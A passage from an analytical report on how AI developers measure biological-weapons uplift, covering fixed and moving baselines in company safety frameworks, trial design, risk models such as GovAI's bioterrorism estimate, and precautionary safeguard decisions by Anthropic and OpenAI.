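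A model's measured uplift also depends on the order of releases. Suppose two companies have finished equally capable models, each of which would raise the success rate from 2% to 6%. Whichever model is released first triples the rate, and the second adds nothing, even though the models are equally capable. A rule that compares each model only with what is already public therefore rewards a company for waiting until a competitor has released first.

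A fixed baseline avoids these problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says it prevents a "shifting goalpost", in which each new model seems to add little because general resources have also improved. This apparently small contribution could hide an increase in absolute capability that society needs to respond to.

But a fixed baseline becomes less informative with time. Once models help much more than the tools of 2021 did, nearly every later model will too, so a developer can't use the comparison to tell an ordinary upgrade from a worrying one. The Forum also worries that companies can't keep to a fixed standard if competitors ignore it. Its members have a commercial interest in that argument, although it may still be true.

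A developer could use both baselines. It could act if a single release doubles the success rate achievable with public models, or if all releases since a fixed year have together doubled it. In the example, the second rule would apply from the third release onwards. The developer would then have to justify each further increase instead of counting from zero again with each release.

### Which baselines companies use

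METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks in which AI companies set out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's two reports show that its members mostly agree that the central biological question is whether a model would significantly help people with limited expertise, but not on what the model should be compared with. The baselines in the table are those the Forum reported in mid-2025, except for OpenAI's.

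| Company | Baseline | Fixed or moving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "tools available in 2021" | Fixed |
| Anthropic | "2023-level online resources" | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind | None named in the biological threshold | Unclear |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Moving |
| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Moving |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Moving |

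OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model as High in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so this baseline excludes the chatbots that most people now use. For AI's ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI instead compares a model's effect with what its own researchers could do in 2024.

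OpenAI's later governance document keeps 2021 as the baseline for the middle of its three tiers. Its lowest tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", but names no year. Now that search engines include AI, a model could fit both descriptions if it were no more useful than today's web search but helped a novice much more than the tools of 2021. The higher tier would presumably apply, but the two descriptions will overlap more as search improves.

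OpenAI's definition uses 2021 as its baseline, but the year alone doesn't determine how to measure the difference. Infobae reports that OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High after it passed the company's thresholds on three of four evaluations, with an adjustment for refusals. These evaluations test the model but don't include people working with the tools of 2021, so the comparison in the definition remains a judgement.

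Anthropic's baseline was more specific about the attacker. In the version of its policy that the Frontier Model Forum quotes, the attacker has funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. The 2023 cutoff is less clear. GPT-4 came out that March, so "online resources" could mean the web alone or the web with a capable chatbot, and the measured uplift would be quite different between the two.

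Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Gupta and colleagues quote its 2026 document as naming "textbooks, internet, existing AI". OpenAI also uses "net new", but to decide which kinds of risk to track, and it does not count frontier AI among the existing tools. The two companies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model that only equals its competitors.

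Amazon's framework and its trial use different baselines. The framework compares a model with publicly available research and existing tools, which by 2026 included many chatbots. But the control group in the study by Gupta and colleagues had a traditional search engine. The trial therefore measured what the model adds to traditional search, which is probably more than it adds to the tools people have. This makes the radiological finding weaker evidence about the release decision, but it is still relevant to how much AI has changed attack planning.

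Some of this wording may be out of date. METR lists version 3.0 of Google's framework, while the Forum quoted version 2.0. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework's High and Critical levels at the end of October.

### What companies may do when a competitor is less careful

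OpenAI and Anthropic used fixed baselines to decide how dangerous a model was, but both allowed themselves to consider other companies' models when they chose safeguards.

In the OpenAI framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to recommend a release. One of the things it considers is the baseline risk from other developers' models and the safeguards on them. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

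1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It announces the change publicly.
3. Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's clause, as the Frontier Model Forum described it, could apply earlier, before a competitor had released anything, provided the competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to remain more careful than that competitor and to push for regulation.

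Google went further in making its own commitments conditional. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones, because the "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It might also relax its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That last condition is weak for biology, because biological attacks are so rare that a few months without one after a release would be likely even if the model had made them several times more common.

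The promise to stay ahead of the least careful competitor limits a race to the bottom, but doesn't prevent one. Suppose the strength of safeguards could be scored out of 100, and two companies are at 90 when a newcomer releases a similar model at 20. Both could drop to 21 and keep the promise. OpenAI's first condition is supposed to stop this by requiring the company to judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk. But OpenAI makes that judgement after the newcomer has already raised the risk, so the condition has a moving baseline too.

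These clauses are also hard to apply honestly, because a company can't easily find out how well a competitor's safeguards work. The Forum suggests that developers match the safety standards of the field as a whole and share enough information, publicly or privately, to make this possible.

### If an equal model is already public

The argument for these clauses is that withholding a model does not stop an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere, but does deprive researchers, doctors and security staff of a useful tool. In the example, if public models already allowed 6% of novices to succeed, withholding another model with the same success rate would not lower that share.

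This argument is good when the alternative is equal, but an equal benchmark score doesn't show that, because the attacker also has to get the public model to help. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have identical weights but give users different help, because they refuse different questions and are available to different people. A company therefore can't justify releasing a model without safeguards by pointing to an equally capable model that has them.

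Two equally capable models can also pose more risk than one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards of any one model, independently of the others. With two models, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and with five it is about 41%. Real chances are not independent, because a trick that works on one model often works on others, but each new model still gives the attacker another attempt. If an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards is already public, a new model doesn't add this risk, because the attacker doesn't need another attempt.

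Releasing a model that seems to add nothing can also make an existing risk permanent. If the public alternative runs on a company's servers, the company can later improve its safeguards and lower the baseline. But if another developer has by then published the weights of an equally capable model, those improvements no longer lower the baseline, because people can use the published model instead.

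An agreement between several companies might help even when one company's restraint would achieve nothing. If two companies will each hold back a model only if the other does, each can correctly argue that acting alone is pointless, and both models will come out unless the companies agree to hold them back together. Google's remark about the social value of safeguards is as much an argument for such coordination as a reason for one company to do less.

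The risk can be large even when the marginal effect of a release is small. If a company adds a sixth equally dangerous model to five existing ones, its release may have an uplift ratio of 1, even though people using any of the six can do things that nobody could in 2021. The existence of five equally dangerous models may justify the company's release, but it is also a reason for the government to worry about all six.

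### How quickly the baseline moves

For models that people use through a company's website, the baseline changes on the day of release. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a company can prevent access to a capability by restricting its own model only for about that long.

Two hypothetical delays illustrate how much the length of the delay matters on SecureBio's virology test. If open-weight models were five months behind GPT-6 Astra on this test, an attacker could already have had a model that matched GPT-5.5 with no enforceable safeguards, and Astra's lead would be four points. If they were 17 months behind, they would only match o3, and the lead would be 12 points.

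The delay for dangerous knowledge may differ from the delay for general ability. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers could leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data. Such a developer might publish a model nearly as good as the best closed ones at programming but far behind them in virology. A comparison of general ability would then overstate the biological baseline.

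The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Six months is enough time to find and fix many software flaws, which is why early access for defenders makes sense in cybersecurity. It is probably too short to build up vaccine production or change the law on DNA orders. A company that argues for releasing a model because equally capable ones will soon be public should therefore explain what would happen during the delay if it waited.

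### Why control groups without AI are becoming artificial

A trial with a non-AI baseline needs people who don't use AI, and this is becoming harder to arrange. Transformer observes that most people now ask chatbots the questions they would have typed into a search engine three years earlier. Researchers can hand out restricted devices, as Active Site did, but participants in a long trial can still use AI on their own phones when they go home.

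How much secret AI use shrinks the measured uplift depends on how common it is. Let c be the share of the control group who do it, and assume they get the same benefit as the group with the model:

observed control rate = (1 − c) × rate without model + c × rate with model

Suppose the true rates are 5% without the model and 20% with it, a ratio of 4. If a fifth of the control group use AI, the observed control rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The ratio falls to 2.5 and the difference falls from 15 points to 12. Four out of 76 of Active Site's participants admitted to using AI, and even that level of use would lower the ratio to about 3.5.

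Researchers who know c can correct the difference by dividing it by 1 − c, and 12 ÷ 0.8 gives the true 15 points. But they usually have to estimate c from what participants admit. The people who use AI secretly may also differ from the rest, for example because they are stuck or especially keen to finish.

Perfectly enforcing a ban on chatbots would create a different problem. Someone who has relied on chatbots for three years may have become worse at searching through papers, or may never have learned how. If researchers take the chatbot away for a few hours, that person may do worse than a similar person did in 2021, and the model's uplift will look too large. Uplift can also look too small, because people remember things that AI taught them before the trial, and some of the pages they find in an ordinary search will contain text that a model wrote.

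A control group without AI is still the best available way to estimate how much AI as a whole adds, although in 2026 such a group neither recreates the conditions of 2021 nor represents how an ordinary person would work. For a release decision, a more realistic control group would have the public models and the internet, while the other group would also have the new model.

Such a trial is easier to run, since nobody has to stop the control group from using chatbots. But the effect will usually be much smaller, so the comparison that best suits a release decision is also the hardest to measure in a trial with people. With the sample-size formula used earlier for the Active Site trial, a one-sided test with 80% power needs about 290 people in each group to detect an increase from 2% to 6%, and about 6,400 to detect an increase from 5% to 6%.

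Researchers could instead give the same task to three groups: one without AI, one with public models and one with the new model. A moderately sized trial might then show clearly what public models add to ordinary tools, even if it could rule out only a large further increase from the new model.

Another way to save money is to reuse an old control group. Active Site has already measured what 76 novices could do with the internet and no AI, and a later trial could give new participants the same tasks with newer models. That would keep the baseline fixed and avoid the difficulty of finding people who will work without AI. However, participants would not be randomly assigned to the two groups. The new participants might be better at laboratory work, or might have read about the tasks since the first results came out, and either would look like uplift from the model.

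## How is measured uplift turned into an estimate of risk?

Once a trial has measured uplift against a suitable baseline, a simple model can turn the result into an estimate of harm. It multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = capable actors × chance that one attempts an attack that year × chance of success × damage

Capable actors here are people with enough education and money to make a serious attempt. Marginal risk is the difference between this product with and without the AI model.

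Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100,000 capable actors and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If 1% of attempts succeed and a successful attack kills a million people, expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although nobody dies in most years because a successful attack happens only about once in a thousand years. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to 3,000 deaths a year, so the marginal risk is 2,000 deaths a year.

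If the model changes nothing else, the risk ratio of 3 means that expected harm triples. The number of extra deaths also depends on the other three quantities. If only one capable person in 100 million attempted an attack each year, the same ratio would add 20 deaths a year. Two people who accept the same trial result can therefore give estimates of the marginal risk that differ by a factor of 100.

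### A chain of seven steps

The chance of success is usually a product too. In Olvera's example of seven steps with a 50% chance each, the overall chance is 0.8%. If a model raises two of the steps to 90%, it becomes:

0.9² × 0.5⁵ ≈ 2.5%

Success is now 3.2 times as likely, but the gain is less than two percentage points and about 39 attempts in 40 still fail.

Suppose that one of the other five steps has only a 0.1% chance and the model can't help with it. Access to equipment might be such a step, since Olvera cites military research that identifies it as a primary limit on non-state groups. The overall chance is one in 64,000 without the model and about one in 20,000 with it. The ratio is still 3.2, but the gain is only a few thousandths of a percentage point. Even a model that made the other six steps certain couldn't raise the overall chance above 0.1%.

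A trial that leaves out the hardest step can measure the uplift ratio correctly and still give a misleading idea of the danger. Active Site's results, for example, don't account for the difficulty of setting up a laboratory.

### When the same people succeed at every step

Multiplying average success rates ignores differences in skill like those among Active Site's participants, and the error can be large.

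Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance at each of the seven steps, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but the overall success rate is:

½ × 0.8⁷ + ½ × 0.2⁷ ≈ 10.5%

This is 13 times the 0.8% from multiplying the averages, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. If a model again raises two steps to 90% for everyone, the success rate becomes 13.3%. The ratio is now only 1.3, although the gain has grown to 2.8 percentage points. In this example, treating the steps as independent underestimates the total risk and the number of extra successes, and overestimates the ratio.

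### GovAI's estimate for one kind of attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute, is a detailed attempt to turn a trial result into an estimate of deaths per year. It considers only "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organization. The attackers make and release a virus, and the attack counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate also leaves out weapons that don't spread from person to person.

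Righetti's model has six inputs, which he multiplies together:

| Input | Main evidence | His rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | Statistics on degrees and wealth | High |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Expert forecasts, error rates in other technical work | Low |
| Share of those who would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | Past terrorist plots, other crimes, forecasts | Medium |
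| Share of those who would try in a given year | Past plots, other rare kinds of violence, forecasts | Low |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Interviews with experts, published reviews | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Natural epidemics | High |

Nobody has made and released an epidemic virus in this way, so Righetti relied heavily on reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with a known frequency. To estimate how often people overcome practical obstacles, for example, he looked at terrorists' attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, plots against US presidents, and high-value heists. He also drew on interviews and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters.

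He tried to avoid treating the steps as independent. People who could make a virus at home would be unusually able or determined, so he gave them a better chance of overcoming the other obstacles than the general population. He made this adjustment by judgement, and its size isn't entirely clear. For people without a biology PhD, he gives 50% in the text but 33% or 26% in the tables.

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus and carry out an attack without further help from AI. Very few would want to, so he puts the chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% a year.

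He then supposes a trial in which access to the newest AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The AI also lets them write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, on which the teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5. The trial's control group would have the internet and AI models from 2023, so the baseline would be fixed but include some AI.

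| | Baseline | With AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to 10%. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at roughly $100 billion. (Multiplying 0.15% by his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 a year, not 2,000. His results are medians from simulations, and medians of skewed quantities don't multiply neatly.)

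The scenario is hypothetical, since no published trial has found a gain of this kind. The rough interval for Active Site's result reached only 6 points, and the tasks were probably easier. The estimate is useful mainly for deciding in advance how seriously to take such a finding.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

The change that a laboratory trial would measure accounts for less than half of Righetti's increase. He also assumes that the AI would help biology PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people would attempt an attack once it looked easier. His central estimates for the three groups are:

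| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million such people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Multiplying these figures by his 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic roughly reproduces his totals. Making the changes one after another then shows how much each adds:

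| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates do better in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs do too | 0.59% |
| So does everyone else | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and everyone else attempt twice as many attacks | 1.14% |

The 10-point gain among STEM graduates triples the risk by itself. Doubling the number of attempts adds the most, 0.45 points, but a laboratory trial can't measure a change in attempts. The doubling adds this much because it comes last in the calculation, when many more people could succeed. At the baseline success rates, it would add only about 0.04 points. Righetti warns that ignoring this interaction could lead to a large underestimate. He may be right that people are more willing to try something that looks achievable, but the doubling is an assumption.

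He assumes that the share of people who overcome the other obstacles stays the same, because two effects cancel out. The AI would help with planning, but the people who could make a virus would be less exceptional, so more of them would fail at the other obstacles. If the AI helped only in the laboratory, the risk would therefore rise by less than the table suggests.

In another scenario, AI or other technology also helps someone identify a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays the same and the chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year because each epidemic is deadlier. A trial that counts how many people complete a task would not detect most of this difference.

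### How far the reviewers disagreed

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters read a draft of the report and made their own estimates. They were free to depart from what the model implied. The chance of an epidemic is per year:

| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Median of the experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |

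Individual reviewers' answers varied more than the medians, which are close. For some inputs, one reviewer's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile lay entirely above another's, so each gave at most a 5% chance that the true value fell within the other's range. The groups' ranges were also wider for questions further removed from things people can count. They spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

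Agreement between the medians is weak support for Righetti's figures, because all the reviewers had seen his reasoning and estimates. The larger survey is a better check, because its participants answered without seeing either. On the question Righetti considers most comparable, they put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to about 2% with AI. That question also covered laboratory accidents, which may explain the higher numbers. Other informed people therefore seem to expect a large proportional increase too, but these estimates are still opinions about something that has never happened.

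In their comments, the reviewers disagreed about how people would behave as much as about biology. Several thought people with technical degrees would be less likely to become terrorists, while two thought they would be more likely. One expected Covid to put people off biological weapons. Another doubted that someone good at the science would also be good at avoiding detection, which is an argument against Righetti's adjustment for unusually able attackers.

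### Many novices or a few experts

The extra risk from helping a group depends on how large the group is, how much the model helps its members, what share of them would attempt an attack, and how much damage they would do. On Righetti's baseline figures, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success rate by one percentage point adds as much risk as raising biology PhDs' rate by five points. There are over 130 times as many STEM graduates, but he thinks PhDs are ten times as likely to attempt an attack and more likely to overcome the other obstacles.

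This balance is sensitive to the assumptions. If PhDs were no more likely than STEM graduates to attempt an attack, they would need a gain of about 52 points to match a one-point gain among the graduates. But one reviewer thought biologists with PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. If the true factor were 100, a gain of a twentieth of a point for PhDs would be enough. A small uplift for many novices can therefore matter much more or much less than a large one for a few experts.

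Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model to compare the biological risk from many weak actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. An actor has to pass a series of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power (skill, money and other resources) along an S-shaped curve, so actors with little power nearly always fail and those with a lot nearly always succeed. Power follows a power-law distribution, in which weak actors are very common and strong ones increasingly rare.

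The number of steps largely determines who is dangerous. To see why, suppose there are 100,000 novices with a 20% chance at each step and 1,000 experts with an 80% chance, and that all of them try:

| Steps | Novices who succeed | Experts who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 210 |
| 5 | 32 | 328 |
| 3 | 800 | 512 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 640 |

With seven steps, almost every successful attacker is an expert, even though novices outnumber experts 100 to 1. With three steps, most successful attackers are novices. In the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, weaker actors can likewise quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source of an attack when the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

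A model that completely took over four of the seven steps would multiply the number of successful experts by 2.4 and the number of successful novices by more than 600. A cyber agent can come close to taking over steps completely. A chatbot that advises on laboratory work only makes steps easier, so it would probably change the balance between novices and experts less.

Montague's (2023) reply describes Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract supports this only for attacks that take few steps. Montague recommends that governments concentrate on intelligence gathering to detect the large research programmes needed for the most dangerous agents. That makes sense if an attack takes many difficult steps, but it would do little against thousands of people who need only a few easy ones.

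Experts and novices also have different baselines. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already or would work it out. Publishing it can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers. The same reasoning applies to what a model tells its users.

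### The inputs that trials don't supply

Laboratory trials measure one of Righetti's six inputs, the share of people who could make a virus, using harmless substitutes. Planning trials are relevant to the obstacles outside the laboratory, but someone still has to guess how much a better plan raises the chance of success. The number of people in each group comes from statistics, and the chance and size of an epidemic come mainly from biology and the history of disease.

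Even the laboratory success rate may be too high for real attackers, because they may give up while paid volunteers keep coming in. From past plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that about half of those still trying drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. But a trial could also understate how much a model adds by saving time. If a model cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would still be trying at the end.

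Intent is the weakest input. Righetti's sources for how many people would attempt an attack give very different answers:

| Source | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Surveys of extreme beliefs and willingness to use violence | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound |
| Past plots involving unconventional weapons | about 0.01 |
| Attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Forecasts for STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100, as an upper bound |

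The highest figure is five million times the lowest. Righetti found some of the forecasts unreasonably high and suspected that participants had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 for STEM graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. That range alone can change the graduates' share of the risk a hundredfold, whereas the dispute over Active Site's result is about whether a model halves or doubles the success rate.

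Historical records can't narrow the range much. The public record shows about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, and an event or heavy media coverage can inspire imitators.

A trial can't measure deterrence either, because its volunteers have nothing to fear. A real attacker may worry about being caught, infecting themselves or killing people on their own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. A model that makes success more likely removes one reason not to try, but not these others. A chatbot on a company's servers may even add a reason, since the user has to reveal part of the plan to a company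 that could report it. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't take that risk.

Larger trials wouldn't settle any of this. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be better able to estimate intent, since their private information may include plots that never became public.

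## When should absolute capability count without measured uplift?

A company with a finished model has to decide within weeks whether to release it and with which safeguards. By then it usually has benchmark scores and expert opinions, but rarely a trial large enough to settle whether the model helps people do something they couldn't do before. It can treat high capability as sufficient reason for precautions, or wait for evidence of uplift.

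### The case for acting on capability alone

Trials like Active Site's take so long that newer models come out before the results do. If companies took precautions only after a trial had found uplift, nearly every model would lack them during the months when it was the most capable one available.

An average over ordinary participants can also hide a model's effect on the people who matter most. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. Suppose one participant in 50 is unusually able, and a model raises that person's chance of success from 10% to 60%, while the other 49 always fail. The average success rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, so a group of 75 people with the model would most likely produce one success or none. The trial would show no effect, even though the model had made the most dangerous participants six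 times as likely to succeed.

A novel threat may have no baseline against which to measure uplift. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If a particular kind of weapon has never been made, researchers don't know how far skilled people would get without a model, and they can't ethically ask people to try.

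Finally, the two possible mistakes are not equally easy to correct. A company can remove an unnecessary filter in a day, but nobody can recall published weights or undo an epidemic. A precaution is worth taking if:

P(model gives serious uplift) × harm the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Righetti valued the extra deaths in his hypothetical scenario at about $100 billion a year. If safeguards would prevent half of that harm and cost $1 billion a year in lost research, they are worth having whenever the scenario has more than a 2% chance of being right. A high benchmark score is only weak evidence of uplift, but it doesn't take much evidence to raise the chance above 2%.

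This calculation can justify too much. If the possible harm is large enough, a similar argument would support restricting textbooks and search engines. The calculation justifies a precaution only if the precaution would prevent the harm, and that depends on what people can do without the model.

### The case for requiring evidence of uplift

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that the public evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The group came from universities, research institutes and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, and included Kapoor and Bommasani, who had developed the marginal-risk framework for open models.

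Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" of unclear significance. The firm Gryphon Scientific was involved in all but the first. They concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

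They also warned that help with finding information might not carry over to the later, physical steps of an attack, and they knew of no study that had tested this. They made three recommendations to researchers and policymakers:

1. Analyse the whole chain from intention to harm, instead of only testing what a model knows.
2. Concentrate on models built or adapted for biology, instead of all general-purpose models.
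3. Work out more precisely how a model would lead to physical harm, and test this with proper controls under realistic conditions.

The conclusion about chatbots was stronger than such small trials could support, and later planning trials found large gains. But the Active Site trial was much closer to the kind of study they wanted, and its result fits their warning.

The advice to concentrate on biological models has held up less well. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its general-purpose models could predict which altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than a simple use of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on proteins. Peppin and colleagues expected such assessments to need repeating. They described harm from AI in biology as a future risk and wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

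The case for requiring evidence of uplift holds whatever those early trials found, because a capability score can't distinguish a new hazard from an existing one. Someone using a university library could do very well on an open-book test of dangerous knowledge, but nobody thinks the library should close for that reason. The same problem appears in Amazon's study, where the chemical and radiological plans had similar ratings but different findings on uplift.

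Restrictions also burden legitimate science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some abilities an attacker could misuse are also useful for medical research, so it is hard to block misuse without hampering the research. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic said intent is hard to determine in such cases, and did not take them as evidence of an imminent threat "currently uplifted by Claude".

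Attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly blocks other people. Suppose a million people use a model for legitimate biology and ten use it to plan attacks. A filter that blocks nine of the attackers and 1% of the legitimate users would block 10,000 legitimate users, or about 1,100 for each attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine attackers do next. If they can get equally good help from a search engine, the filter has taken a useful tool from 10,000 people without making anyone safer.

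### When both groups succeed

In a hypothetical trial, novices get money, a basic laboratory and several months to make a harmless virus from start to finish. If 60% succeed with only the internet and 62% succeed with a model as well, the risk ratio is 1.03 and uplift is close to zero. The result would still be far more alarming than that of Active Site's trial, where about 6% of people finished the core tasks.

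| Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1 point | No urgent need on this evidence |
| 5% | 60% | 55 points | The model |
| 60% | 62% | 2 points | Materials, screening and public health |

In the last row, perfect safeguards on the model would reduce the success rate from 62% to 60%, leaving about 97% of the danger in place. A company that looked only at the model's capability would restrict it and achieve almost nothing. Releasing the model based on uplift alone would be reasonable, but the company might never mention that most novices could make a virus without the model. Researchers should therefore report the control group's success rate as a separate finding.

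Many of the remedies for this case are already known. Manheim told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. One such measure is screening, in which companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. A 2023 US executive order would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but President Trump rescinded it. He ordered a replacement with wider coverage, which was not issued by the deadline. In February 2026, US law still did not require screening, though two senators had just introduced a bill on the subject.

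*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also proposes using AI to detect outbreaks and screening people who want access to biological design tools. It points out that models built for biology can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection against their misuse has to come from outside the models.

Better defences can also raise a model's uplift. Suppose 60% of novices succeed without the model and 62% succeed with it. DNA screening is then introduced, and the rates fall to 5% without the model and 20% with it, because the model helps some novices evade the screening. Uplift has risen from 2 points to 15, although the model is the same. Safeguards on the model, which were nearly useless before, are now worth having. A finding of no uplift therefore holds only for the defences in place at the time of the trial.

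### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before it knew whether the model needed them. Its policy set a capability threshold that concerned significant help for people with a basic scientific or technical background. The policy required the safeguards if a model reached that threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

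Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic "could not rule out" that the model needed Level 3 protections. The company added that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it, and that it wanted to practice using the safeguards before they became necessary.

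Anthropic had not established how much uplift Opus 4 gave, but it still designed the safeguards around uplift. They targeted extended help that adds to what people can do without language models, not single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Separate AI filters watched the conversations and blocked a narrow range of content. Because the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, Anthropic offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. It also said it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary level if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

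In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High for biological risk. It was the first OpenAI product to receive that classification, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

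The test results alone would hardly have required the decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and scored below the median expert on written questions about laboratory protocols. It answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours any other model. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its errors could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

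None of the seven biological and chemical evaluations that OpenAI listed compared people who had the model with people who didn't. OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High level, and that several seemingly minor increases can together take a model past it. This reasoning accounts for small increases that a comparison with the previous model would miss. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the decision as an example of essential precaution.

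The same reasoning makes a precaution hard to end, because a nearly dangerous model is always a reason to keep the precaution in place. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, it repeated that it lacked definitive evidence. In December 2025, according to Transformer, it was still describing a new model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe harm.

### Why Anthropic found one threshold reached but not the other

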